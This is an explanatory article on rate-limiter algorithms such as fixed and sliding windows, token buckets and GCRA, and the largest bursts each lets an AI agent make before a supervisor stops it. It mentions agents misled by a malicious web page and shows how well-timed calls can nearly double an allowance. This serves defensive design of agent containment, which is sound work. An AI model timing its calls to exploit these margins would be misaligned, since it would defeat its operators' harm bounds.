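# Token-bucket, sliding-window and concurrency limits, and the bursts each lets an AI agent make

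## What does a rate limit count, and what does it promise?

A rate limit caps how often a program may use a service, for example at a set number of requests a minute or emails a day. Most services that programs reach over the internet have one, usually for commercial and technical reasons. OpenAI says it sets limits to guard against misuse, share access fairly and manage the load on its servers.

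Rate limits are now also used to limit the harm AI agents can do. An agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and does it by calling other software. Some of those calls are *actions*, meaning they have an effect outside the agent, such as sending an email or deleting a database record. When an agent goes wrong because of a bug, a misread instruction or a malicious web page, a rate limit may be the only thing limiting the number of harmful actions until a person notices and stops it. How well it does so depends mostly on details that the stated rate doesn't include.

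An agent that sends email for an office worker might have a limit of 60 messages a minute. This stated figure is the *nominal limit*, and 60 is realistic. Google gives each Gmail user in a software project 6,000 "quota units" a minute, and sending a message uses 100, so an agent can send 60 messages a minute. If it reads one message before each send, it can send only 50, because fetching a message uses another 20 units. Amazon SES, the bulk email service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), has a trial mode that allows one email a second, or nominally 60 a minute, according to AWS's *Service quotas in Amazon SES*.

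### The limiter and its key

The *limiter* is the component that applies the rule. It checks each call the agent makes against a running count and determines how to handle it. The *key* is the identity the count belongs to, which may be a user, a project, an organisation, a single agent or an API key (the secret string a program presents to identify itself).

No standard settles what the key should be. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defines the web's standard reply for "too many requests", but expressly leaves open how a server identifies the user and counts requests. A server might identify users by login or by cookie, and might count requests to one resource or across many servers. Providers have chosen differently. OpenAI counts per organisation and per project, not per user. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, which covers the Claude models, describes limits on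 the whole organisation, with optional lower limits for the "workspaces" inside it. Gmail counts each send against both the user and the project, and the project's allowance is 1,200,000 units a minute, enough for 12,000 emails. A limit of "60 a minute" therefore applies to one key, so an agent that acts for two Gmail users has two allowances of 60.

Limits also differ in what they count. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a draft standard for telling programs how much allowance they have left, defines three units: requests, bytes of content, and requests running at the same time. Amazon SES counts recipients, while the limit of 60 in the Gmail example applies to messages, each of which can have up to 500 recipients.

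"Token" has two meanings, and both appear in the same documents. In a *token bucket*, a common algorithm for limiters, tokens are permissions that build up in a bucket at a steady rate, and each call uses some of them. For a language model, a token is a unit of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Anthropic uses the token bucket algorithm and also sets limits in input and output tokens per minute. For example, a customer on its Start tier may have Claude Fable 5.2 read 500,000 tokens of new input a minute, and a token bucket enforces this limit. From here on, *credit* means a unit in a bucket and *model token* means a unit of text.

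### What happens to the excess

When a call goes over the limit, the limiter can refuse it, delay it, or let it through and record that it was over. These options are older than web services. Le Boudec and Thiran's *Network Calculus* lists them for ATM, a telecommunications technology that carries data in small fixed-size cells. The network discards the excess cells, holds them in a buffer, or tags them to be dropped first if it becomes congested.

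Refusal is the norm for web services. The server answers with HTTP status code 429, "Too Many Requests", and may add a Retry-After field that gives the number of seconds to wait. A server under attack may skip the courtesy and drop the connection. Amazon SES also refuses: as AWS explains, the call fails with a throttling error and the service does not keep the email to send later. For the email agent this means that the excess message does not go out, at least not yet. OpenAI's official software libraries retry automatically after many such refusals, and an agent with similar code will keep offering the same email until the limiter admits it. In that case the refusal has only postponed the action. (OpenAI does count failed requests towards the per-minute limit, so a program that resends continuously gets nowhere.)

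A limiter that delays excess requests holds them in a queue. *An Introduction to Network Calculus* (Le Boudec, 2019) gives the example of a Linux traffic limiter in which a packet waits if the bucket holds too few credits, and leaves as soon as there are enough. A queue works better for well-behaved programs, but it can let harm continue after the agent has been stopped. Suppose the agent submits 600 emails at once and the limiter releases one a second, so the queue takes ten minutes to drain. If someone switches the agent off after the first minute but doesn't empty the queue, about 540 more emails go out.

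Flagging a call but letting it through doesn't limit anything, though the flag is useful if somebody reads it in time. The draft by Polli and colleagues permits a server to serve a request from a client that has no allowance left, and includes an example of this.

Refusals can also come late. Google's *Resolve errors* warns that several minutes may pass between a user exceeding Gmail's daily sending limit and the first 429. It also says that a success reply does not prove that the email went out. So an agent making 60 send calls a minute might make 180 more during a three-minute delay, and its operator could not tell from the replies how many of those emails reached anyone.

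A rate limit is therefore a fairly weak promise. It doesn't guarantee service. Anthropic describes its figures as maximums, not guaranteed minimums, and OpenAI may return a "slow_down" error code when traffic rises too quickly, even if the customer is within every published limit. Someone who wants to contain an agent cares about the maximum and doesn't need a guaranteed minimum. But the maximum can also be less strict than it appears, depending on which quantity the published number describes.

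### Four quantities under one name

People say "the rate limit" and mean any of four things.

The *burst* is the number of calls that get through at once or nearly at once. The *sustained rate* is the average rate the limiter allows over a long period. A *concurrency limit* caps the number of calls in progress, meaning calls that have started but not finished. A *cumulative cap* limits the total the agent has accumulated since some starting point, and it does not refill until a person resets it or a new calendar period begins.

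A limit on one of these can leave the others unlimited. The clearest example is a rate limit, which doesn't cap the total. At 60 messages a minute, the email agent could send 86,400 in a day without breaking its rate limit. Gmail prevents this with a separate rule that allows a paying Workspace user 2,000 messages a day, which an agent at full speed would use up in 33 minutes and 20 seconds. Google measures the day as a rolling 24 hours, so this is strictly a very long window rather than a cumulative cap, but the difference hardly matters for an agent that somebody stops the same afternoon. Anthropic's monthly spending cap is cumulative. Once an organisation on the Start tier has spent $500, its calls fail until the first of the next month, unless it obtains a higher limit.

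The rate of calls is easy to confuse with the number in progress. Ten workers that each wait one second for a reply make ten calls a second. If replies start to arrive in a tenth of a second, the same workers make a hundred calls a second, with still only ten in progress. In a post for SES customers, AWS warns that their send rate can climb higher than they intended because their emails got smaller or the network got faster. Yet in the same post, under the label "rate limiting", AWS advises them to limit the number of concurrent calls. Gmail has separate per-user limits for rate and concurrent requests.

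Providers are vaguest about how large a burst can be and how long it can last. AWS's *Managing your Amazon SES sending limits* defines the sending rate as the most emails SES will accept each second, then adds that customers can exceed it "for short bursts, but not for sustained periods of time". In *Clarification on SES sending rate quota*, a post on AWS's forum, a developer with an allowance of 14 emails a second and 2,500 to send asked whether they could send 30 in one second, and whether they could keep that up for five seconds. The developer had found nothing more precise elsewhere than the phrase "short burst".

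### The envelope

A fair comparison between limiters needs one description that covers bursts and long-run averages together. The *envelope*, written E(t), does this. It is the most calls a limiter can admit in any interval of length t, wherever the interval starts. In symbols, let A(t) be the number of calls admitted before time t. Then for every starting time s and every length t,

A(s + t) − A(s) ≤ E(t),

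and E(t) is the smallest number for which this holds no matter how the agent times its calls.

The idea comes from the study of communication networks. In his doctoral thesis, *A Calculus for Network Delay and a Note on Topologies*, Cruz (1987) wanted to bound the delays in a network without assuming anything about the probabilities of traffic. He assumed a "burstiness constraint", under which the data a stream carries in any interval stays below a value that depends on the interval's length. This work grew into network calculus, the branch of mathematics that gave Le Boudec and Thiran's book its title. They call such a bound an *arrival curve* and stress that it applies to overlapping intervals, so it isn't limited to intervals that start on the minute. Any valid upper bound is an arrival curve, and E(t) is the lowest. The textbook *Deterministic Network Calculus* uses the word "envelope"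 and also traces it to Cruz. Avoiding probabilities suits agents well because nobody has a good statistical model of how an agent will behave once it has gone wrong.

A limit of "60 a minute" doesn't specify how calls may be spaced within the minute. Anthropic notes that it might enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second. Another service might accept 60 calls in the same instant and then nothing for the rest of the minute. Both fit the stated limit. If each call sends an email, an agent can send at most 1 in the first second under the stricter limiter and 60 under the looser one. After ten seconds the maximums are 10 and 60, and after a full minute both are 60. (Some common algorithms admit more than 60 in certain minutes.) If each email has one recipient and a supervisor can stop the agent within ten seconds, the choice of limiter determines whether up to 10 or up to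 60 people get an email they should not have had.

A tight limit on a short interval also limits longer ones, because any interval of length s + t splits into a piece of length s and a piece of length t, so E(s + t) can never be more than E(s) + E(t). One call a second therefore implies at most 60 a minute. But 60 a minute implies only that no second contains more than 60, which for most purposes is no help. Polli and colleagues warn that a client with a long-window quota may "by chance or on purpose" use most of its allowance in a much shorter time, and they recommend adding a short window alongside the long one. One of their examples combines limits of 10 a second, 60 a minute and 1,000 an hour. A call has to pass all three, so the envelope lies at or below the lowest of them at every length. The email agent could still send 60 messages in six seconds and reach its hourly 1,000 in a little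 over 16 minutes.

E(t) directly gives three of the four quantities. The burst is its value for very short intervals, the sustained rate is E(t) divided by t when t is large, and a cumulative cap is the height at which the curve goes flat. E(t) doesn't give the number of calls in progress, because that depends on how long each call takes as well as how many the limiter admits.

The envelope also bounds what matters for harm, the number of actions an agent can take from its first harmful action until it can no longer act. The length of this period is the *stop time*, T. The period can begin at any moment, including the worst, such as just after a quiet spell in which the agent has saved up its whole allowance. E(T) holds whenever the period begins, unlike a bound that holds only from the top of each minute, but it covers only the actions that go through that limiter under that key.

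### Why agents strain these limits

An envelope describes the worst case, which is rare for human users. Someone writing each message by hand will not come near 60 a minute, so a provider can set the limit there and treat the unused allowance as harmless. Ordinary programs can go faster, but they mostly follow a fixed routine that their developer has tested. An agent decides on its calls as it goes, issues many of them in parallel, and can carry on until the limiter refuses. If it gets stuck in a loop, it will use every call the limiter allows. Providers have begun to react. When Google (2026) introduced tools that let agents work in its office software, it also announced new usage tiers, citing the risks of "large-scale agentic actions", including the unintended export of large amounts of data. Google began adjusting its Gmail, Calendar and Drive quotas on 1 May 2026, and expects fewer than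 1% of active developers to need more than the standard tier. For GitHub, the code-hosting company, the problem was cost. Its customers' agents ran for so long, and so many at a time, that a handful of requests could cost more than the price of the customer's plan.

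## How large a burst can fixed and sliding windows let through?

Many limiters count calls over a window of time, using a limit L and a window length W. If an email agent may send 60 messages a minute, L is 60 and W is 60 seconds. Programmers enforce such a rule with one of three common algorithms, and a provider could advertise any of them as "60 a minute". The distinction behind these algorithms dates back to at least 1990, when Berger, Eckberg and colleagues distinguished "jumping" windows from "moving" ones in *Performance Characterizations of Traffic Monitoring, and Associated Control, Mechanisms*, a comparison of ways to police traffic on ATM networks.

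### The fixed-window counter

A fixed-window counter divides time into blocks of length W, usually aligned to the clock, and keeps one count per key. When a call arrives, the limiter does the following:

1. It works out which block the current time falls in.
2. If the block has changed since the last call, it sets the count back to zero.
3. If the count is below L, it adds one and admits the call. Otherwise it refuses.

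Because the count resets every minute, the agent can send 60 emails in the last instant of 12:00 and another 60 in the first instant of 12:01. Neither minute contains more than 60, but 120 emails go out almost at once. The teaching site Scrimba tried this with a limit of 100 and got 200 calls through.

To find the envelope, count the blocks that an interval of length t can touch. An interval of a minute or less can overlap two blocks. A slightly longer one can overlap three: the end of one block, the whole of the next and the start of another. In general the number is at most ⌈t/W⌉ + 1, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and each block contributes at most L calls. So

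E(t) = L(⌈t/W⌉ + 1).

An agent reaches this maximum by using the first block's allowance at the end of that block and the last block's at the start of that one. With a limit of 60 a minute, it can send 120 emails in any interval up to a minute, 180 in 61 seconds and 660 in ten minutes. The total never exceeds what a steady 60 a minute would allow by more than 120 emails, so the sustained rate is still 60 a minute.

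An agent can get the double allowance without planning to. Suppose it goes wrong at a random moment, with its allowance unused, and keeps retrying whatever the limiter refuses. It sends 60 emails straight away and 60 more when the next minute starts, so unless it happened to start exactly on the minute, it has sent 120 within its first 60 seconds. If a supervisor stops it after ten seconds, there is a one-in-six chance that a reset fell within those ten seconds and the total is 120 instead of 60. The limiter's responses may also help the agent time its requests. *Build 5 Rate Limiters with Redis* (Johnston, 2026), a tutorial for a database that many limiters use to store their counts, gives code for a fixed window that returns the time left until the reset with each refusal.

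Clock-aligned windows also renew everyone's allowance at the same moment. Upstash, a database host, warns of "stampedes" at the start of each window. Polli and colleagues suggest that servers add random variation to the waiting times they announce.

Some limiters start the window at the first call instead. In the Python library limits, a first call at 00:00:45 opens a one-minute window that closes at 00:01:45 (*Rate Limiting Strategies*). This spreads out the resets of different clients but barely reduces the burst. The agent can send one email to open the window, wait, then send 59 just before it closes and 60 just after, so 119 emails go out almost at once instead of 120.

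### The sliding-window log

A sliding-window log stores the time of every call it admits. When a call arrives, the limiter deletes entries that are at least W old, then admits the call if fewer than L remain.

There is no reset to exploit here. Any interval of length W contains at most L calls, wherever it starts, and a longer interval splits into ⌈t/W⌉ pieces of at most that length. So

E(t) = L⌈t/W⌉,

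which is exactly L less than the fixed window at every length. The email agent can send 60 at once instead of 120, and 600 in ten minutes instead of 660.

The difference between fixed and sliding windows can matter more when the windows are long. If Google counted Gmail's limit of 2,000 messages a day by calendar day instead of over a rolling 24 hours, an agent sending 60 a minute could use one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after, sending 4,000 emails in about 67 minutes.

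A sliding-window log allows bursts because it doesn't restrict how calls are spaced inside the window, so 60 emails in the same millisecond are within the rule. The code in Johnston's tutorial attaches a random number to each entry so that calls with identical timestamps don't overwrite each other. People often say that a sliding window allows no bursts, and the tutorial's comparison table puts "No bursts" next to the log, but this is wrong. Elsewhere the tutorial correctly says that the log allows no *boundary* bursts.

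After such a burst the agent can send nothing for a minute. Then all 60 entries expire together and it can send another 60. If it had spread its calls out, the entries would expire at the same spacing. In an example from the limits library's documentation, the limit is 10 calls a minute, and a client makes one call at 10 seconds, two at 20, four at 30 and three at 50. At 71 seconds the first entry has expired, so a new call succeeds. Another call one second later fails, because the oldest remaining entry is only 52 seconds old.

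A log can prevent bursts if it also refuses any call that comes too soon after the previous one, as in *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (Guan, 2026). With a minimum gap of one second, the email agent's burst is a single message. The gap alone prevents the larger burst, so it would do the same for a fixed window.

### The sliding-window counter

The third algorithm approximates the log without storing the individual times. It keeps two counts, P for the previous block and C for the current one, and assumes that the calls in the previous block were evenly spread. When a fraction e of the current block has passed, it estimates the number of calls in the last W as

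P(1 − e) + C.

It admits a new call if the estimate, with that call included, is no more than L.

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, chose this method for its rate limiter. Desgats's *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* gives an example with a limit of 50 requests a minute. A client made 42 requests in the previous minute and has made 18 in the current one, which began 15 seconds ago. Three quarters of the previous minute still falls within the last 60 seconds, so the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, just under the limit.

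The estimate is 49.5 no matter when in the previous minute the 42 requests came, but the true number could be quite different. If all 42 came in the first 15 seconds of that minute, the client has made only 18 requests in the last 60 seconds. If they all came later, it has made 60 and is well over the limit.

An agent can get many more emails through than this. Suppose the email agent has been idle for at least a minute and then sends 60 emails just before 12:01:00. At 12:01:00 the estimate is 60, so the limiter refuses everything. One second later the previous minute's weight has dropped by a sixtieth, the estimate is 59, and one email gets through. Another gets through every second after that. By 12:01:59 the agent has sent 59 more emails, for a total of 119 within one minute.

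The total over one window length can therefore come close to 2L, and the source code of rate-net, a rate-limiting library for the Rust language, carries a comment that says so. But the agent can't send more than L at once. At the start of a new block the previous block still counts in full, so the agent can't put two full allowances side by side. (Some programs are off by one. Scrimba measured 101 calls across a boundary with a limit of 100. A check like Johnston's, which compares the estimate with the limit before adding the new call, can let one extra through.)

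For longer intervals the same reasoning gives

E(t) ≤ L + Lt/W,

a burst of L followed by a steady stream at the nominal rate. Holding calls back in one block lets the agent send more at the start of the next, but only as many as it held back. A token bucket that holds L credits has the same bound.

The sliding-window counter approximates the log better when someone can stop the agent quickly. In ten seconds the counter admits at most 69 emails, compared with 60 for the log and 120 for the fixed window. In a full minute it admits up to 119, almost as many as the fixed window. An agent that starts at a random moment and keeps retrying will send about 90 emails in its first minute on average.

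Implementations also differ in whether they count refused calls. Johnston's code checks the estimate first and counts only the calls it allows. ClassDojo's *Even Better Rate Limiting* counts every call before checking. With this second method and a limit of 60, an agent that made 240 attempts in one minute would start the next with an estimate of 240 and get nothing through for at least 45 seconds. Counting refusals slows an agent that retries blindly, but it doesn't change the worst-case burst, because an agent that times its calls well has no refusals.

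### Dividing the window more finely

ClassDojo gives its own example of the counter's weakness. With a limit of 100 calls a minute, a client that makes 100 calls at the end of one minute can make 25 more about 16 seconds later. The company suggests counting in half-minute blocks. The limiter then counts the current block and the one before it in full, and only the block before those loses weight as time passes. In the example, the client would not be able to make any more calls 16 seconds later.

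Using finer blocks helps less than it seems to. With half-minute blocks, the 100 calls count in full for 30 seconds, then fade to nothing over the next 30. The client can make new calls as the old ones fade, so it can still make almost 200 in one minute. The half-minute blocks do guarantee that no interval shorter than 30 seconds contains more than 100 calls. With six ten-second blocks, the same would hold for any interval shorter than 50 seconds.

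Microsoft's web framework ASP.NET Core also divides the window into segments, but it doesn't fade out old calls gradually. Kahbazi, Balliauw and Anderson explain in *Rate limiting middleware in ASP.NET Core* that its limiter returns all of a segment's calls to the allowance at once when the segment expires. In their example, the limit is 100 requests per 30 seconds and the window has three segments, so requests made during the first ten seconds become available again at 30 seconds. An agent could therefore make 100 requests just before the ten-second mark and 100 more at 30 seconds, which is 200 in little over 20 seconds.

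All of these are called "sliding window", but the term can also mean something else. *Pricing4APIs* (2023), a formal model of how services set prices and limits, calls a window sliding if it begins with the first call it counts, which the limits library calls a fixed window. Depending on the provider's definition, a "sliding" limit of 60 might allow a burst of 60 calls or 119. *Pricing4APIs* also observes that most documentation doesn't say which type of window applies, so customers have to find out by testing.

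### Why good accuracy figures don't bound an agent

Cloudflare tested the sliding-window counter on its own traffic in 2017. Desgats reports that out of 400 million requests from 270,000 sources, the counter wrongly allowed or limited 0.003%, or about 12,000 requests. Its estimate of a source's rate was off by 6% on average. It let through three sources that were above the threshold, each by less than 15%, and blocked no source that was below it.

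None of those three came anywhere near the excess of almost 100% that the algorithm permits. The figures describe how Cloudflare's visitors behaved in 2017 as much as how the algorithm works. An error in the estimate only leads to a wrong decision if the true count and the estimate fall on opposite sides of the limit. A client that stays far below the limit will hardly ever trigger one, however uneven its traffic. An agent that retries until the limiter admits it is at the limit all the time. And a client that chooses when to call can arrange its calls so that the assumption of an even spread is as wrong as possible. (Cloudflare also updates its counts slightly late, which is a separate source of excess.)

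Berger and colleagues described the general problem in 1990. A monitor that reacts quickly and rarely raises false alarms has to tolerate some traffic above the agreed level. They noted that a "sophisticated and malicious end-device" could use this margin to send too much without being flagged. For the sliding-window counter, the margin is one extra allowance, which the agent can't take in every window because its long-run average still can't exceed L per W.

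Their remedy was to define acceptable traffic as whatever the monitoring algorithm, with its exact settings, accepts. For someone who runs an agent, that means planning for the largest burst the limiter can let through. If 119 emails in a minute would be too many, a counter set to 60 is the wrong limiter, even if it is almost always accurate.

### Memory, and the cost of a long window

The log has the lowest envelope, but not everyone uses it, mostly because it takes more memory. Guan puts a fixed-window counter at 16 bytes per user and a log at 8 bytes for every call the limit allows. For a million users with a limit of 100, the counters take 16 megabytes and the logs take 800. The sliding-window counter stores only two numbers per key.

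Processing can be the bigger problem. ClassDojo first used a log and found that deleting expired entries took longer the more calls a client had made, so a client that flooded the service could slow down the rate limiter itself. After the company switched to the counter, the load on its database processor in tests fell from about 40% to about 1%.

These memory requirements matter to a provider with millions of customers, but they shouldn't worry a company that wants to limit its own agents. By Guan's formula, the logs for a thousand agents at 60 calls a minute each would take up 480,000 bytes, which is less than one photograph.

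The length of the window usually matters more than the algorithm. Limits of 60 a minute, 3,600 an hour and 86,400 a day all have the same average, but a log with a one-day window would let the agent send all 86,400 at once. Long windows can also leave honest users with a long wait if they use up their limit early. Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates for websites, used sliding windows that mostly lasted a week. *Scaling Our Rate Limits to Prepare for a Billion Active Certificates* (Frank, 2025) reports that subscribers could use up a week's limit in moments by repeating the same request, and then had to wait out the rest of the week. Let's Encrypt has since changed its algorithm. Some subscribers to Anthropic's Claude Code had a similar problem in March 2026, when they found their five-hour allowance gone within one or two hours, according to MacRumors' *Claude Code Users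 Report Rapid Rate Limit Drain, Suspect Bug* (2026).

The lockout is useful for containing a faulty agent. If the window is longer than the time needed to stop the agent, a sliding-window log limits the agent to L actions before then. A supervisor who might need an hour to stop it could set a limit of 100 emails an hour and know that no more than 100 will go out. A limit of 60 a minute would allow 3,600 in that hour.

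A short window is still worth adding to the long one, as Polli and colleagues advise. ClassDojo and the limits library both give the example of a limit of 2 a second. Even as a fixed window, that would hold the email agent to 22 messages in any ten seconds. The subscriptions for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have combined a five-hour quota with a weekly one. Woolf (2026), in *What's the deal with all the random weekly quota resets for agents*, explains that the shorter quota spreads the load on the servers and the weekly one stops customers from using a month's worth in a day.

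These bounds assume that nobody resets the count by hand. Providers sometimes do, often to make up for technical faults. OpenAI reset the weekly Codex quota six times in two weeks in July 2026, mostly without announcing it through official channels. Each reset can let an agent use as much as one full allowance on top of the bound calculated from L and W.

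## How large a burst can a token bucket or leaky bucket let through?

A token bucket restores the allowance gradually, rather than all at once when a window resets. For each key, the limiter keeps a bucket that holds at most b credits and gains r credits a second until it is full. Each call uses one credit, and the limiter refuses a call if less than one credit is left. For an email agent with a limit of 60 messages a minute, r is one credit a second. The nominal limit doesn't determine b, which could be 10, 60 or 1,000.

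### Working out the refill

A program doesn't have to add credits every second. It can store the number of credits and the time of the last call, and calculate the refill when the next call arrives:

1. Multiply the time since the last call by r, and add the result to the credits.
2. If that makes more than b, reduce it to b.
3. If there is at least one credit, remove one and admit the call. Otherwise refuse it.
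4. Store the new number of credits and the current time.

The programmer Tony Finch gives a five-line version on his blog, dotat.at (2026). His version also deducts credit for refused calls. At one credit a second, an agent that has emptied the bucket and keeps retrying twice a second gets no calls through until it pauses for more than two seconds.

The refill needs to be gradual. If a timer added 60 credits all at once every minute, a bucket with room for 60 would behave exactly like a fixed window.

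### The envelope

At the start of an interval of length t, the bucket holds at most b credits. It gains at most rt more during the interval, and every admitted call uses one. So the limiter can't admit more than

E(t) = b + rt

calls, rounded down to a whole number. An agent reaches this maximum if the bucket is full when it starts and it then spends each new credit as it arrives. Le Boudec and Thiran also prove the reverse: if a stream of calls never exceeds b + rt in any interval, the bucket admits all of it.

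If b equals the nominal limit of 60 messages a minute, the email agent can send 60 at once and then one a second, for a total of 70 in ten seconds and 120 in the first minute. (The 120th goes out exactly 60 seconds after the first.) In general, a bucket that holds one window's allowance L lets through 2L in the first window. With b = 10, the agent can send 10 at once, 20 in ten seconds and 70 in a minute.

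A bucket keeps every minute to 60 requests only if its size, b, plus a minute's refill is at most 60. A bucket that holds 10 credits and gains 50 a minute meets this limit, but its sustained rate is only 50 requests a minute.

In another post, under his username fanf (2026), Finch argues that the doubling only seems generous, because a client has a full bucket only if it was quiet beforehand and so is using an allowance it saved. This is a good argument about server load but not about harm, since a quiet morning doesn't help the people who get the wrong emails at noon. An agent that sends only a few emails an hour also has a full bucket nearly all the time, so it can nearly always make the largest burst. Starting the bucket empty would help only once, because it fills up during the first quiet minute.

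The same post sketches a hybrid limiter, which lets a client burst until it has used its whole quota for a window and then makes it space out its calls. Finch isn't sure the hybrid is a good idea. An agent could get around it by leaving one call of its quota unused. With a quota of 60, the agent could send one email to open the window, 58 just before the window closes and 60 just after.

The burst can be very large compared with the refill rate. EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual servers, limits launches with a bucket that holds 1,000 credits and gains two a second. An agent with access to it could launch 1,020 servers in ten seconds, whereas the refill rate alone would allow 20.

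AWS also sells a token-bucket limiter for its customers' own services, with separate settings for rate and burst. But AWS's *Throttle requests to your HTTP APIs for better throughput in API Gateway* describes the limits as targets applied on a "best-effort basis", and says other factors can also cause overruns. So b + rt is a guaranteed maximum only if the limiter applies the algorithm exactly.

### How long a burst lasts

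If an agent makes c calls a second and c is more than r, a full bucket loses c − r credits a second. It empties after b/(c − r) seconds, and by then the agent has made bc/(c − r) calls, all of them admitted.

With b = 60 and one new credit a second, an agent that sends ten emails a second empties the bucket in under seven seconds, after about 66 emails. At two a second, the bucket lasts a minute and lets through 120 emails. At 66 a minute, 10% over the limit, it lasts ten minutes and lets through about 660. fanf counts this slow reaction to moderate excess as a disadvantage of the token bucket. A supervisor who treats the first refusal as a warning would hear about the fastest agent within seconds but about the slowest only after ten minutes.

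### Two limiters called "leaky bucket"

A leaky bucket can be either a meter or a queue. Le Boudec and Thiran describe the meter as a bucket of size b that starts empty and leaks r units of fluid a second. Each call adds one unit, and a call that would make the bucket overflow breaks the limit. The fluid level is always b minus the number of credits in the matching token bucket. The two "simply count in opposite directions" (dotat.at), so they have the same envelope.

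A leaky-bucket queue holds back calls that come too fast and releases them at a steady rate. The web server nginx has one, and its *Module ngx_http_limit_req_module* gives an example with a rate of one request a second and "burst=5". If ten requests arrive together, nginx processes one immediately, spreads five over the next five seconds and refuses four. Here "burst" means the number of places in the queue, and requests never come out faster than one a second.

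Adding the "nodelay" option to the configuration turns the queue into a meter, so six of the ten requests go through at once instead of one. The option is described in *http_limit_req module*, part of the documentation for Angie, an nginx spin-off.

The queue releases at most 1 + rt calls in any interval of length t, but it can delay them. If the email agent's queue holds 60 messages, the last message in a full queue waits a minute.

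The waiting emails still go out, though, unless somebody empties the queue. With q places in the queue, the eventual total is up to q + 1 + rt, the same as for a meter with a capacity of q + 1.

A queue can also let a burst through. Le Boudec and Thiran's lecture slides on network calculus describe a "greedy shaper", which stores calls in a buffer and releases each one as soon as the envelope allows. If the envelope is 60 + t, the shaper releases 60 emails at once and delays only the rest.

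### The Generic Cell Rate Algorithm

The Generic Cell Rate Algorithm, or GCRA, makes the same decisions as a token bucket but stores only one timestamp per key. It comes from ATM networks, hence the "cell" in its name. *Rate Limiting, Cells, and GCRA* (2015), by the programmer brandur, recommends it to web developers. GCRA doesn't need the background process that leaky-bucket programs normally used to drain every bucket in turn. If that process stalled, the buckets stayed full and the limiter refused calls it should have admitted.

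The stored time is the *theoretical arrival time*, when the next call would be due if calls came at an even spacing of 1/r seconds. A call may come early, but by no more than a tolerance τ. When a call arrives, the limiter does the following:

1. It subtracts τ from the stored time. If the call has come before that, the limiter refuses it and leaves the stored time alone.
2. Otherwise it admits the call. It takes the stored time or the current time, whichever is later, adds 1/r and stores the result.

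Suppose the email agent has a limit of one message a second and a tolerance of two seconds, and makes five calls. All times are in seconds.

| Call | Arrives at | Stored time before | Earliest time allowed | Result | Stored time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 | admitted | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | −1.0 | admitted | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | admitted | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 1.0 | refused | 3.0 |
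| 5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | admitted | 4.0 |

A token bucket with three credits would give the same results. When the fourth call arrives, that bucket holds 0.3 of a credit, and when the fifth arrives, it holds exactly one. The stored time is when the bucket will be full again, and the number of credits can be calculated from it.

The tolerance is two seconds but the burst is three calls, because the first call is on time and doesn't need any tolerance. In general,

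b = rτ + 1,

which is Le Boudec and Thiran's result in this notation. Programmers often get confused by the extra 1, and limiters differ in which of the two numbers they ask for. In brandur, in *redis-cell*, the documentation of a limiter for the Redis database, a "max_burst" of 15 gives a total limit of 16. Let's Encrypt's limiter takes b itself, so a burst setting of 20 admits 20 calls, including the first. The organisation's blog post about the algorithm is less clear. Frank gives an example with one request a second and a tolerance of three requests, and says that three can arrive back to back. Under the rule she describes, a tolerance of three seconds would admit four. Finch's code on dotat.at errs in the other direction. It requires something to be left in the bucket after each deduction, so a quota of 60 admits only 59 calls at once.

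One call more or less hardly matters when the limit is 60 emails, but if an operator wants to allow only one database deletion at a time, a setting of 1 in redis-cell would let two through. An operator can check the actual burst size by sending harmless calls to an idle limiter and counting how many succeed.

GCRA also depends on an accurate clock. If several servers share the stored time but their clocks disagree, a server with a slow clock refuses calls too often, and one with a fast clock admits calls too early. A clock that jumps forward by a minute refills the whole bucket in the 60-a-minute example. *Rate Limiting, Cells, and GCRA* suggests that all servers take the time from the database that stores the limits.

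### What changed at Let's Encrypt

Let's Encrypt now uses GCRA, partly because its week-long windows could lock a subscriber out for days and partly because of the load on its databases. Its old limiter counted rows in a database table at every check, and Frank reports that by 2023 this had begun to endanger the databases' reliability. A patch in 2022 had already let subscribers earn back requests gradually under one of the limits, which cut the wait to about 1.4 days. The new system extended this idea and moved the limits to Redis. Operations on the old databases fell by 80%, and reads of the busiest table fell by more than 99%. The new limiter stores one time per key, and the number of stored times more than doubled within a week, to over 30 million, without noticeably slowing it.

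Let's Encrypt's *Rate Limits* (2025) describes a limit of 50 certificates per registered domain every seven days, with the allowance refilling at one certificate every 202 minutes. A subscriber who uses all 50 at once waits less than three and a half hours for the next one, but would wait a week under a sliding window of the same size. Both limits allow a burst of 50, but a bucket that starts full allows 100 certificates in the first week, while the window allows 50.

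This was a good tradeoff for Let's Encrypt, because most of the people it locked out had just made a mistake. It is a bad one for containing an agent, because a bucket with b = 100 that refills at 100 emails an hour lets a faulty agent send 200 in its first hour, while a sliding-window log with the same hourly rate holds it to 100.

Let's Encrypt has a stricter rule for software that keeps failing, because clients that repeatedly request certificates and almost never succeed made nearly half of all order attempts. Each combination of account and domain name now has a bucket that allows 1,152 failures, regains one a day and refills completely after any success. Software that fails ten times a day uses up a net nine, so it empties the bucket in 128 days. At 120 failures a day, that takes about ten days. Let's Encrypt then refuses further requests from that account for that name until the subscriber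 unpauses it on a website. A fault that lasts long enough therefore needs a person's attention, which an ordinary bucket never requires.

Let's Encrypt can also adjust burst and rate separately. In an example from its limiter's documentation, pkg.go.dev's *ratelimits* (2026), one account gets 600 orders every three hours instead of 300, but its burst stays at 300. An operator could do the same for an agent that needs to do more work over a day but doesn't need a larger burst.

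### Does obeying a sliding window satisfy a bucket?

Mortezaagha and Rahgozar (2026), in *Planning Ahead Under Rate Limits*, prove that a schedule of calls built for a sliding window is also safe under a token bucket. Their bucket holds up to L credits, starts full and gains L credits every 60 seconds. It admits every call if the schedule uses at most L credits in every 60-second window, wherever the window starts.

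The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the bucket refuses a call, and let u be the time since it was last full. It has gained Lu/60 credits in that time, so the calls made since then, including the refused one, must need more than L + Lu/60 credits. But it takes at most u/60 + 1 windows to cover that period, and the calls in each window need at most L credits. The calls therefore need at most L + Lu/60 credits in total, which contradicts the refusal.

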